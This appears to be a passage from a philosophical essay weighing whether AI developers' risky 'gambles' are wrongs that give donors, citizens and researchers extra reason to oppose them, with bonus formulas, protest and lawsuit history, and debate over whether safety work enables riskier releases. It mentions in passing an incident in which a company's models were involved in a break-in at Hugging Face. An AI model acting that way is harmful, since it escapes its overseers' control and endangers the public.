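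Murphy is writing about duties to help, not duties to avoid endangering people. If we extend his view to the donor, her fair share of the cost of stopping the gamble would be nothing, because there would be no gamble if everyone behaved as they should. She would still owe a share of the cost of fighting the disease, which would exist anyway. Wrongness would then weaken her duty instead of strengthening it, which is hard to accept. If one child has fallen into a pond and a stranger has thrown in another, a passer-by's duty to save the second is surely no weaker.

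*Slack Taking and Burden Dumping* (Finley 2023) explains the unfairness better. John wrongs the child he ignores, and he also wrongs Jane by leaving his share of the work to her, but she still has a duty to do at least some of it. A developer that leaves others to pay for its precautions would similarly wrong both the public and the donor. Finley also answers the worry that this excuses people like John. We can still hold John responsible for his share even if we predict that Jane will step in.

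Developers may still take advantage of other people's generosity. Suppose the AI project costs $10 million, and the developer would pay for it if the donor did not. Her gift would then save the developer money without preventing any deaths, so she should fund the disease project instead. But if the developer would never pay, despite its duty to do so, her gift prevents the same 1,000 expected deaths as before. If she could later recover her $10 million from the developer, she would have an excellent reason to fund the AI project first, because she could then fund the disease project as well. But a moral claim to repayment is no use to her unless she can enforce it.

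Liability also affects how the donor should count the costs of prevention to other people. Suppose stopping the gamble would cost the developer $50 million in profits, while containing the outbreak would require closing markets and cost innocent traders $50 million. In discussing civilian deaths in war, Tadros suggests that costs people have a duty to bear count for less when we judge whether a harm is proportionate. If the developer has a duty to give up its profits, the donor can largely ignore that loss, but not the traders'. She then has stronger reason to fund stopping the gamble, even if a wrongful death is no worse than a natural one. The developer's employees may lose their jobs without having done anything wrong, so their losses shouldn't be discounted as much, although on Tadros's view those who have contributed to its work and earned money from it should bear some of the cost.

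## Do citizens have a duty of justice to resist unjust AI risk?

Even if developers paid for all the damage they caused, they would still decide how much risk everyone else bears. A citizen could accept their compensation and still object that they put her at risk without asking her, a complaint she couldn't make about a natural virus. If everyone has a duty to help end injustice, that duty might give her stronger reason to oppose AI risk than to prevent an equally deadly disease.

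### A duty that nobody has to accept

Waldron (1993), in *Special Ties and Natural Duties*, quotes the philosopher John Rawls's statement of the natural duty of justice. Under this duty, people must support and comply with just institutions that exist and apply to them. They must also help to establish just arrangements that don't yet exist, at least when they can do so "without too much cost" to themselves.

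The duty of justice applies to the donor directly, unlike a constraint against gambling with other people's lives. A few companies choose the risk, and the public has no say. Some philosophers call this relation domination, and the duty concerns it rather than harm.

Suppose Congress set up a public board, answerable to voters, to decide which AI gambles may go ahead, and the board approved the developer's gamble without changes. The expected death toll would still be 1,000, so someone who cares only about harm would think the board had achieved nothing, while someone who objects to the companies' power would think it had ended at least part of the injustice.

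The duty doesn't depend on showing that any particular company acts wrongly. Each of three rival companies might have a good lesser-evil defence, given what the others are doing, and it could still be unjust for the three to decide for everyone. The duty may therefore give the donor little reason to stop a single gamble if the developer can take another one next year. She would have more reason to fund a project that changes who decides.

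Some philosophers deny that third parties have any such duty. As Waldron notes, Robert Nozick held that A's right not to be attacked by B gives a third person, C, neither a duty nor a justification for restraining B. Waldron replies that the pursuit of justice is a moral imperative. He contrasts justice with truth, since people who lack just institutions have to help set them up, while someone who has no theory about something doesn't offend against truth.

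### Insiders and outsiders

Waldron mainly asks why people owe more to their own country's institutions than to equally just ones elsewhere. He answers that a person is an insider to an institution if part of its purpose is to deal justly with her claims. New Zealand's welfare system exists to treat New Zealanders fairly, so they must accept its decisions. The French are outsiders and only have to avoid undermining it.

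Even this limited duty can matter. In 1985 French agents bombed a Greenpeace ship in Auckland harbour, killing an activist, and many people believe that French officials then urged the agents to lie in court. Waldron thinks obstructing New Zealand's justice system was a further wrong, even though the officials had never promised to support that system or benefited from it.

*Waldron's Defence of the Natural Duty of Justice Revisited* objects that Waldron conflates the natural duty of justice with the duty not to harm. This matters to the donor because she doesn't sabotage anyone's institutions by ignoring AI, so Waldron's French example can't show that she has to do anything. A duty of justice to act would have to come from Rawls's requirement to help establish just arrangements, which applies only when helping would not burden her too much.

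AI risk also makes it harder to say who is an insider. A developer in San Francisco could endanger people in Nairobi, who have no vote in American elections. Waldron follows Immanuel Kant, who thought that people who can't avoid living side by side must enter a shared legal order. Waldron adds that this order has to expand as their dealings do. He also suggests that there may be no moral basis for condemning outsiders who interfere with an institution to replace it with one that also treats their claims justly. People in Nairobi might therefore have a stronger complaint than Californians, who can at least vote for other candidates.

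Waldron's closest example to the donor's situation is a private institute in Montana that helps homeless people. If the institute is effective, has no competitors, and is right that justice entitles homeless people to much more than the state gives them, Waldron thinks we might have to send it a cheque for whatever amount it decides we should contribute. He admits this conclusion is uncomfortable, but wonders whether the discomfort comes from bad faith about justice.

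A campaign against AI risk would rarely meet these conditions, because several groups compete for support and want different things. A legislature could meet them more easily, so on Waldron's account citizens have more reason to seek a law than to obey any one campaign's demands.

### From obeying the law to resisting injustice

Philosophers usually appeal to the natural duty of justice to explain why people should obey the law. In *A Duty to Resist* (2018), Candice Delmas argues that the main grounds for obeying the law make resistance obligatory, not just permissible, under unjust conditions, according to Crooked Timber's *a superb new book on the duty of resistance* (2018). She appeals to the natural duty of justice, fairness, the duty to rescue people in danger, and the ties between members of a society. According to Northeastern University's *A Duty to Resist*, she thinks the duty to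 resist can hold even in legitimate states.

According to *A Duty to Resist* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Delmas uses "resistance" broadly, to cover petitions, strikes and boycotts as well as work through ordinary political channels. She also defends some uncivil disobedience, meaning disobedience that is covert, evasive, offensive or violent. People who helped runaway slaves escape, for example, had to act in secret.

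Her argument from the natural duty of justice covers cases where a state wrongs people who aren't its members, keeps an important issue off the political agenda, or leaves the public ignorant. AI risk has some of these features. American companies endanger foreigners, and the public often learns only afterwards how a company's models have behaved, as with the break-in at Hugging Face. But ordinary trade secrets differ from a government policy of hiding the truth, so the comparison depends on what the public needs to know.

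The Criminal Law and Criminal Justice Books review of Delmas's *A Duty to Resist* argues that she never makes clear how grounds for obeying the law support duties to resist. The connection is clearest for the natural duty of justice, because Rawls already requires people to help establish just arrangements. That supports a duty to press for a better law, but breaking the present one needs a separate justification.

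The Notre Dame reviewer also suggests that resistance might look more like a right than a duty if a theory of it started from the point of view of the oppressed, because they often bear most of the burdens of resisting and should have a large say in when to act. With AI, most of the people who might resist are also potential victims. A person can usually decide for herself how much to sacrifice for her own safety, but that doesn't settle what she owes to others in the same danger.

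### Does everyone have this duty?

Hattori (2023), in *Third Party Duty of Justice*, asks when bystanders must stop an injustice as a matter of justice, and not only out of sympathy. She argues that they have this duty only if they hold a role connected with justice. The ideal person for that role is both in a suitable position to act ("responsible") and motivated to act well ("committed").

Judges and many public officials hold such roles. Employees of businesses that have accepted human rights standards can hold them too, as can people whose long public commitment to a cause has led others to rely on them. On Hattori's view, private people who belong to no suitable organisation, or who don't speak up for justice consistently and impartially, have no duty of justice to intervene.

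An official who inspects AI companies could therefore have this duty when an ordinary donor does not. The donor's reason to protect the public from the gamble would be humanitarian, like her reason to fight the outbreak, so she would have no additional reason to favour the AI project over fighting the outbreak. Hattori also limits her argument to grave human rights violations such as killing and torture, which she treats as unquestionably unjust, but people disagree about whether AI development is unjust at all.

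Her restriction is partly meant to exclude self-appointed enforcers, such as a hacker who breaks into a dictatorship's network in the name of justice. This justifies caution about who uses force or breaks into computers, but nobody needs special credentials to write to a legislator. It seems more plausible that every citizen has a modest duty of justice and that people in certain roles have a more demanding one.

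### What people have done about AI

The mildest way to carry out such a duty is through ordinary politics. In July 2025 the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year ban on state regulation of AI, after state officials and campaigners objected. That October, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. The demand for public support would still apply if every scientist were satisfied, so the statement concerns who decides as well as how dangerous AI is.

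Citizens can also go to court, but suing over a danger that has not yet harmed you is usually hard. Lawsuits about catastrophic risk may therefore depend on public officials, such as the California attorney general, who sued OpenAI in November 2026.

Activists held several peaceful protests in 2026. Hunter (2026) reports in *Photos* that hundreds of people gathered at OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco in July and marched to the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. On 20 October, activists rallied across 50 American cities and college campuses to demand a pause in AI development so that the public and Congress could set limits on it. According to KQED's *'Freeze AI Now'* (2026), about two dozen protesters came to OpenAI's office that day. One of their signs read "We Didn't Elect Big Tech".

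Mills (2026), in *Extinction Rebellion Targets Downing Street Over AI*, describes two more protests. Around 1,000 people joined a rally on 21 November where the campaign group PauseAI demanded a moratorium on advanced AI. On 5 December hundreds marched through London behind giant satirical heads of Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg. The London marchers also objected to the environmental effects of data centres, and some of the signs in San Francisco were about water. The size of a crowd therefore doesn't show how many people object to catastrophic risk, or think it unjust.

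Some protesters have broken the law. Wynd Kaufmyn joined other activists in blocking the entrance to OpenAI's offices in San Francisco because they believed that the race to superhuman AI endangered humanity. ynet's *הראשונה בעולם* (2026) reports that the jury did not accept that this fear justified breaking the law. Kaufmyn received a 14-day jail sentence and said that she was not the one who should be in jail.

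Rawls's limit on the sacrifice that justice requires implies that other citizens don't have to follow Kaufmyn to jail, whether or not she was right to block the door. People who stay at home aren't the developer's accomplices either. Valier (2005) argues in *Complicity and the Bystander to Crime* that standing by while someone else commits a crime can be a culpable failure without amounting to complicity in it. She quotes the philosopher Karl Jaspers's view that we have "a duty to dare, not a duty to choose certain doom". Most people don't need any daring to vote or sign a petition.

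### Legal, disputed and permitted by elected governments

Developers can't answer a complaint about the law itself by replying that building frontier AI is legal. If everything legal were already just, people would have no need to establish new just arrangements. But legality affects which means of resistance are acceptable. Rawls, in *John Rawls on Civil Disobedience*, describes civil disobedience in a fairly just democracy as a conflict between the duty to comply with laws made by a majority and the duty to oppose injustice. A citizen who votes, sues or joins a lawful march avoids this conflict.

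Disagreement about the risk is a more serious objection. Abolitionists knew slavery was happening, but informed people disagree about whether AI has a one-in-ten or a one-in-a-million chance of causing a catastrophe. If the lower figure is right, stopping AI could lead to more deaths than it prevents.

However, people who disagree about the size of a risk can agree that a company with billions of dollars at stake should not settle the question alone. Waldron says most of us think a just institution must settle disagreements about justice by some form of voting among everyone subject to it. So disagreement is a reason to let the public decide, and also a reason for protesters not to impose their estimates on everyone else.

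This can't mean that the public must vote on every product that might hurt someone, since general safety rules usually give it enough control. The demand for a public decision on frontier AI is stronger only if there is credible evidence that the danger is unusually serious. So the size of the risk still matters, although citizens don't need to agree on an exact figure.

Developers can also point out that elected governments know about the risk and have chosen not to stop it. Waldron notes Rawls's view that people who disagree in good faith may have to put up with policies they consider unjust when a just political system produces them. If a legislature examined the evidence and approved the risk, its citizens would have had some say, and the complaint of injustice would be much weaker.

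A legislature has less clearly approved a risk if it has never voted on it. In September 2025, for instance, California passed a law that makes the largest AI developers publish their plans for managing catastrophic risks, but the law doesn't require public approval before a company trains or releases a model.

Protesters, like AI developers, are unelected. An activist who shut down a laboratory by force would be deciding for everyone that its medicines should arrive later, and she accuses the developer of much the same thing. Votes, arguments and peaceful marches don't have this problem, because they leave the decision to others. Blocking an office door is harder to classify, because it interferes with other people's work but mainly draws attention to a decision that the blockaders can't make themselves.

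### Paying more than a fair share

In *The Natural Duty of Justice in Non-Ideal Circumstances*, Valentini raises a problem that would remain even if everyone agreed that AI risk was unjust. Like Miller in his lifeguard case, she separates duties of justice, which people can demand and others may enforce, from beneficence, which means using your own resources to benefit others. She thinks duties of justice are more stringent than duties of beneficence when the stakes are equal.

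This seems to support the AI project. If people endangered by a developer can demand protection as a matter of justice, while people endangered by a natural disease can only ask for help, the donor has a stricter duty to the first group.

But Valentini argues that the natural duty of justice becomes less demanding as more people ignore it. As in Murphy's account of helping, each person owes only a fair share of the work, unless a contract or a role commits her to more. Someone may even do nothing if her share would foreseeably be pointless because too few others will do theirs. Where injustice is worst, the reasons to act come mostly from beneficence.

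Valentini writes about poverty and social institutions, but her reasoning could also apply to AI risk. If the AI project costs $10 million and the donor's fair share as one citizen is $50, justice requires at most $50 from her. The rest of her gift would be beneficence, which gives her just as much reason to fight the disease.

But the donor's gift would stop the gamble even if nobody else contributed, so it is not pointless. She could also have a reason of justice to give more than justice requires, just as a citizen can have good reason to join a protest she has no duty to attend. Valentini's argument therefore does more to weaken the claim that the donor must fund the AI project than the claim that she has an extra reason to fund it.

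### How natural are natural harms?

Unlike the outbreak in the donor example, real diseases and disasters may be partly unjust. If they are, the donor could have an extra reason to prevent them too.

Thomas Pogge argues in *World Poverty and Human Rights* (2002) that rich countries help to cause severe poverty. International rules allow whoever controls a country, even by force, to sell its natural resources and borrow money in its name. This makes coups more rewarding and leaves later governments with the debts. Patents can also make new medicines too expensive for poor patients. According to Hattori, Pogge holds that responsibility for human rights lies first with institutions, and through them with everyone who helps impose those institutions on others.

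If Pogge is right, the donor may be a bystander to AI risk but a contributor to poverty, and her reason to prevent deaths from poverty could be the stronger one. Critics reply that people in poor countries have generally become healthier and richer under the present global order, and that bad domestic institutions explain much of the poverty that remains. Pogge thinks the present order should be compared with a fairer one that rich countries could have created.

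In *The Faces of Injustice* (1990), Judith Shklar doubted that the origin of a harm determines whether it is an injustice or a misfortune. She thought if people could have prevented or reduced a disaster and did nothing, their passivity could be unjust even if the disaster had a natural cause. Her view challenges the donor's comparison more than Pogge's argument does, because it can apply to a disease that nobody helped to cause.

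But if every preventable harm were an injustice, calling a harm unjust would mean only that someone could have prevented it. That couldn't give the donor an extra reason to prevent one harm over another. Shklar's idea is more useful if it applies only to harms that someone had a duty to prevent but didn't, as when officials ignore a warning.

Malaria is partly natural, since mosquitoes spread it. But the United States eliminated it in 1951, and most people who die of it today live in poor countries. Suppose that unjust rules or official neglect account for half the deaths a malaria project would prevent, and that preventing an unjust death carries a bonus, b, of 0.1. If the bonus applies to those deaths, preventing 1,000 deaths from malaria is worth 1,050, while the donor's AI project is worth 1,100. The malaria project would then need to prevent about 1,048 deaths to match the AI project,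 rather than the 1,100 it would need without the bonus. If injustice accounted for all the malaria deaths, preventing 1,000 of them would be worth as much as the AI project.

Whether the malaria project should get the bonus depends on how it prevents deaths. A mosquito net can save a child without changing the rules that left her family poor, just as an emergency team can rescue people after a developer has taken the risk. Valentini thinks that if taxes on the rich are unjustly low, justice requires rich people to campaign for reform, not to give away money privately. By that reasoning, campaigning to change unjust patent rules qualifies for the bonus as much as campaigning to regulate AI does, but buying nets does not. Pogge would extend the bonus further, because he thinks people can make up for their part in an unjust order by protecting its victims.

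A pandemic can start without injustice and become unjust later. A virus can pass from a bat to a farmer without anyone being at fault, but a government that hides the first cases wrongs people who could have taken precautions. In 2021 rich countries bought more Covid-19 vaccine than they needed while many people in poor countries waited for a first dose. The contrast with AI risk is therefore clearest if the donor's disease project stops the outbreak early, before anyone can mishandle it.

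Earthquakes are natural, but whether people die in them depends heavily on how well buildings are constructed. In January 2010 an earthquake in Haiti killed more than 100,000 people, by most estimates. A much stronger one in Chile the following month killed about 500, partly because Chile had stricter building standards. If a school collapses because an inspector took a bribe to ignore weak concrete, the deaths are as wrongful as those below the badly built dam. If it collapses because the town could not afford steel, whether the deaths are unjust depends on why the town was poor. Someone who accepts Pogge's explanation might see more injustice in that collapse than in the risk a careful AI developer takes.

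## What would an extra reason change for a donor or a researcher?

The donor in the original example knows that the developer's gamble is wrong and that her money would stop it, but a real donor usually knows neither. She may doubt that building frontier AI wrongs anyone, and most of the projects she could fund would make AI development a little safer rather than stop it. So even if she believes there is an extra reason to prevent wrongs, only part of it may apply to her choice.

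### Weighing an AI project

This formula illustrates how her doubts combine, though nobody could measure its terms precisely:

Value of an AI project = expected lives saved × (1 + c × s × b)

Here c is the donor's degree of confidence that the risk is wrongful and that any deaths would count as the developer's doing. s is the share of the project's effect that prevents the wrong as well as the harm, and b is still the bonus for preventing a wrongful death. In the original example, c and s are both 1.

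Suppose she thinks c is 0.5 and s is 0.3. The table compares these doubts with certainty for bonuses of 0.01 (about the largest consistent with Bowen's vaccine verdict), 1, and 4 (roughly the minimum needed to justify stopping the push in Footbridge).

| Bonus, b | Multiplier if c = 0.5 and s = 0.3 | Multiplier if c = 1 and s = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.0015 | 1.01 |
| 1 | 1.15 | 2 |
| 4 | 1.6 | 5 |

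None of these multipliers could make up for a tenfold difference in lives saved per dollar. If her money would save 1,000 people from disease or 100 from AI, a bonus of 4 makes the AI project worth as much as saving 160 people from disease, so she should still fund the disease project. Given her doubts, b would have to exceed 60 to change that, or 9 if she had no doubts.

The bonus changes her choice only when the two projects would save similar numbers of lives. If b is 4, she should choose the AI project when it saves more than 62.5 per cent as many lives as the disease project. If b is 0.01, the threshold is 99.85 per cent.

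A researcher choosing a career can reason in the same way. Suppose she expects to save 50 lives a year by working on vaccines and 40 by working on AI safety. A bonus of 4 raises the value of the AI work to 64, so she should choose AI safety. A bonus of 0.01 raises it only to 40.06, so she should still choose vaccines.

She may also be unsure about b. If she thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that b is 4 and a 95 per cent chance that it is 0.01, its average is about 0.21, and the multiplier is about 1.03. Nearly all of that average comes from the small chance that b is large. Averaging over moral views like this is one way to take a view seriously without fully accepting it, though philosophers disagree about whether people should do it.

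Her uncertainty about the number of lives is probably a much bigger problem. If the chance of an AI catastrophe might be one in ten or one in a million, her estimate of the lives saved could be wrong by a factor of 100,000. She also has to lower that estimate because rivals might take over the gamble. Unless she is already confident about these numbers, improving her estimates should help her more than settling whether b is 0.01 or 4.

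### What different kinds of AI safety work prevent

AI projects differ in how much they prevent the wrong itself. The values of s below are rough guesses, and the multipliers assume that c is 0.5 and b is 4.

| Kind of work | How it saves lives | s | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regulation, lawsuits to change a developer's practices, persuading developers | Stops or changes the risky conduct | 0.9 | 2.8 |
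| Technical safety research | Makes the gamble smaller if developers use the results | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| Emergency preparation | Limits the harm after something goes wrong | 0 | 1 |

With a large bonus, these differences could change which AI project the donor should fund. A campaign for regulation that prevents 400 expected deaths would count as much as preventing 1,120 deaths, which is more than an emergency plan that prevents 1,000. With a bonus of 0.01, the campaign would count as much as preventing only about 402.

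The categories are crude. A lawsuit that only wins compensation doesn't belong in the first row, though it might deter another wrong. A shut-off switch or a vaccine stockpile can make the gamble smaller if it is in place before release.

The value of s also depends on why the risk is wrongful. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that safeguards inside AI models are necessary but not sufficient, because the developer still chooses which risks to consider, sets the thresholds and judges whether its own precautions are good enough. The paper argues that incident reports "should ask who decided, not only what the model did". If the risk is wrongful because of this unaccountable power, better safeguards do little to reduce the wrong, and s for technical research is close to zero. If it is wrongful because of the burden on each person, as McCarthy thinks, a safeguard that halves the risk also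 halves the burden, so s could be much higher than 0.3.

Technical work can also prevent one kind of wrong while making another more likely. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue that many current techniques for aligning AI with human goals plausibly increase the danger of people misusing generally intelligent systems, although other approaches need not. Alignment is meant to stop such a system from causing a catastrophe by pursuing goals we don't share, but a system that reliably does what its users want could help some of them commit mass murder.

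Giving extra weight to wrongs could make some safety research less attractive. An alignment technique might prevent 1,000 expected deaths from AI accidents but lead to 200 more murders. Without a bonus for preventing wrongs, its net value is 800 lives. With a bonus of 4, reduced for the donor's doubts about whether accidents are wrongs, the deaths it prevents count as 1,600. Murder is undoubtedly wrong, so the 200 murders get the full bonus and count as 1,000, and the net value falls to 600.

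### Persuading developers or forcing them to stop

A campaigner can tell a developer's executives that their gamble is wrong, threaten them with fines, or try to cut off the company's supply of computer chips. Segev thinks moral persuasion seems better supported than threats, and threats better supported than physical prevention.

The contrast is clearest when the wrong is minor or debatable. We more plausibly have a reason to talk someone out of a harmless lie than to gag him. None of the usual accounts of constraints explains this difference. As Segev notes, they don't even give an onlooker a reason to prevent wrongs by teaching people what morality requires.

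Concern for the wrongdoer's moral record would fit the pattern better, though Segev doubts that this concern is why we should stop him. A pusher's record clearly improves if he changes his mind because pushing is wrong, but it improves less, if at all, if he holds back for fear of prison.

The preference for persuasion may partly reflect the value people place on moral understanding, but Segev finds the distinction "quite robust" even when he tries to set that value aside. So he thinks the intuition may be unreliable, but he doesn't dismiss it.

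The chance of success will usually matter more to the donor than a larger bonus for persuasion. Suppose a gamble carries 1,000 expected deaths, and she can fund either private talks with the executives, which have a 5 per cent chance of stopping it, or a campaign for a binding law, which has a 20 per cent chance. The talks would prevent 50 expected deaths and the campaign 200. Even if persuasion received twice the bonus, 8 instead of 4, the talks would be worth 230 and the campaign 560. Persuasion does have a practical advantage, since executives who agree that a gamble is wrong are less likely to look for loopholes.

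Campaigning for a law also involves an extra step, because the donor pays someone to persuade legislators to restrain the developer. Segev considers a similar case, in which you could make an unwilling onlooker stop the push in Footbridge, and is less certain that you have a reason to do so. It is hard to see why the extra step should matter in itself if the campaign stops the same wrong. Legislators also have a responsibility to protect the public, which makes them more like Miller's lifeguard than an ordinary onlooker.

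A researcher inside an AI company may have a reason that an outside donor lacks. Segev allows that we might have reason to protect the moral records of people close to us, such as our children or friends. If this reason extends to colleagues, the researcher might owe it to hers to tell them that they are making a mistake.

### Could safety work let developers go further?

These calculations assume that safety work makes people safer. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne (2025), in *AI safety*, describe a rock climber who is certain to fall. She is four feet off the ground and asks you for chalk to improve her grip. You shouldn't give it to her, because the chalk will only let her fall from higher up.

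They argue that AI safety work may be like the chalk. They assume that AI will eventually fail badly, for instance by directly causing at least 10,000 deaths, and that the first such failure will be worse the more powerful AI is at the time. Safety work postpones that failure until AI is more powerful, and so makes it worse. If we shouldn't do things we expect to make matters worse, we shouldn't do safety work.

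Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle for anyone who finds the conclusion unacceptable. They don't object to safety measures in general. Sterilising surgical instruments, for example, doesn't make them more dangerous later.

Cappelen and colleagues give reasons to doubt the optimistic view that safety might improve faster than the danger grows. Safety measures depend on fallible people and equipment, and each step towards perfection is harder than the last, just as hitting the centre of a dartboard is much harder than hitting the board. Causing damage doesn't require such precision. Even if safety kept pace with danger on average, a brief lapse could be disastrous, and the later it came, the worse it would be.

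Their argument depends heavily on how likely failure is. Suppose AI would certainly kill 10,000 people without safety work, but with it would kill a million if the work failed and no one otherwise. The work does more good than harm if the chance of failure is below 1 per cent. Three safeguards that each fail a tenth of the time would reduce that chance to 0.1 per cent if they failed independently, but it would stay at 10 per cent if a shared weakness made them all fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) examines whether existing alignment techniques fail independently or share weaknesses. If their failures are largely independent, there is much less reason to treat disaster as certain.

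Focusing on the first failure can also be a mistake. In an example that Cappelen and colleagues discuss, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and a city of 400,000. You can save only the village. If you do, the first attack to succeed will be the much worse one on the town, but you should obviously still save the village. They reply that later AI disasters are less certain than these attacks. An early disaster might lead people to take precautions that prevent a later one, and an industry that seems safe might attract more money and reach catastrophe sooner.

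They are more sympathetic to work that limits the damage. They don't object to developing an antiviral if an AI system is about to infect someone with a deadly virus, provided this doesn't encourage faster AI development. Their argument therefore favours some emergency preparation over technical safety research, whereas an extra reason to prevent wrongs would suggest the opposite order.

On LessWrong, one reader of Cappelen and colleagues objected that the main safety measure many people want is a pause in AI development. Unlike chalk, a pause would bring the climber down while she is only four feet up. Cappelen and colleagues could accept much of this, since they say that taking their conclusion seriously might mean banning some AI research or restricting hardware.

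*Legible vs illegible AI safety problems* argues more narrowly that solving the problems company leaders already recognise may bring a system's release forward, because they are unlikely to release it while they can see a serious problem with it. An earlier release would leave less time to solve the problems they don't recognise. The post recommends making those hidden problems obvious, which it describes as almost as good as solving them.

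A commenter distrusted any argument against doing something good just because other people might respond badly. The post attributes another reply to the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, that solving an obvious problem can teach researchers how to solve a hidden one. Both replies seem reasonable, but neither shows that developers won't take greater risks. If research cuts one system's risk from 2 per cent to 1 per cent, and the developer responds by releasing another system with a 3 per cent risk, the research has increased both the expected harm and the wrong.

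Some people might even prefer small accidents to happen. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, written after the Hugging Face break-in, argues that visible failures make companies and governments take risks more seriously. Work that prevents such failures might therefore be useless or slightly harmful until AI could take over the world.

If a donor refused to pay for a safeguard because she wanted an accident to frighten the government, she would be allowing people to suffer as a means of protecting others. She would resemble Quinn's doctor, who leaves one patient untreated to learn how to save five others. If she instead spent the money on promoting a law because it would save more lives, she might foresee the same accident, but her plan would not depend on it.

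### Do people support AI safety because the risk is unjust?

Some people object to who controls the risk as well as to its size. The protesters carried signs saying that nobody elected the big technology companies, and *The Conscience Fallacy* objects that developers judge their own conduct. Neither complaint requires a wrongful death to count for more than a natural one. Someone could think b is 0 and still want the public to decide which risks it faces, though she would have to say how many lives she would give up for that.

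AlgorithmWatch's *AGI and longtermist abstractions* defends another way of setting priorities. The organisation supports considering long-term risks and using evidence to have a positive impact, but it thinks that effective altruism, which tries to do the most good with limited resources, and longtermism, which emphasises the long-term future, have gaps when applied to AI's social and political effects. It also objects that these movements have powerful supporters and receive "outsized resources". A donor who shared its concerns might want to know who gains power from a project, as well as how many lives it would save.

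People who care only about impact can still favour work that targets developers' conduct. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* argues that companies will do commercially useful safety research anyway, so paying for more of it changes little. It recommends funding political campaigns by groups such as ControlAI and MIRI, partly because they receive much less money than technical research. This argument doesn't depend on the risk being unjust. A donor who thinks b is 4 might choose the same campaigns because they prevent wrongs.

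For a researcher, the choice may also depend on whether she would be helping a wrongdoer. A commenter on *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research* asked whether 80,000 Hours improves AI companies' reputations by recommending jobs at them. A researcher who takes such a job might also make her employer look more responsible than it is. If the company is wronging the public, her own conduct may be objectionable, and she is no longer just a bystander. The formula doesn't cover that objection because it only measures reasons to prevent what other people do.
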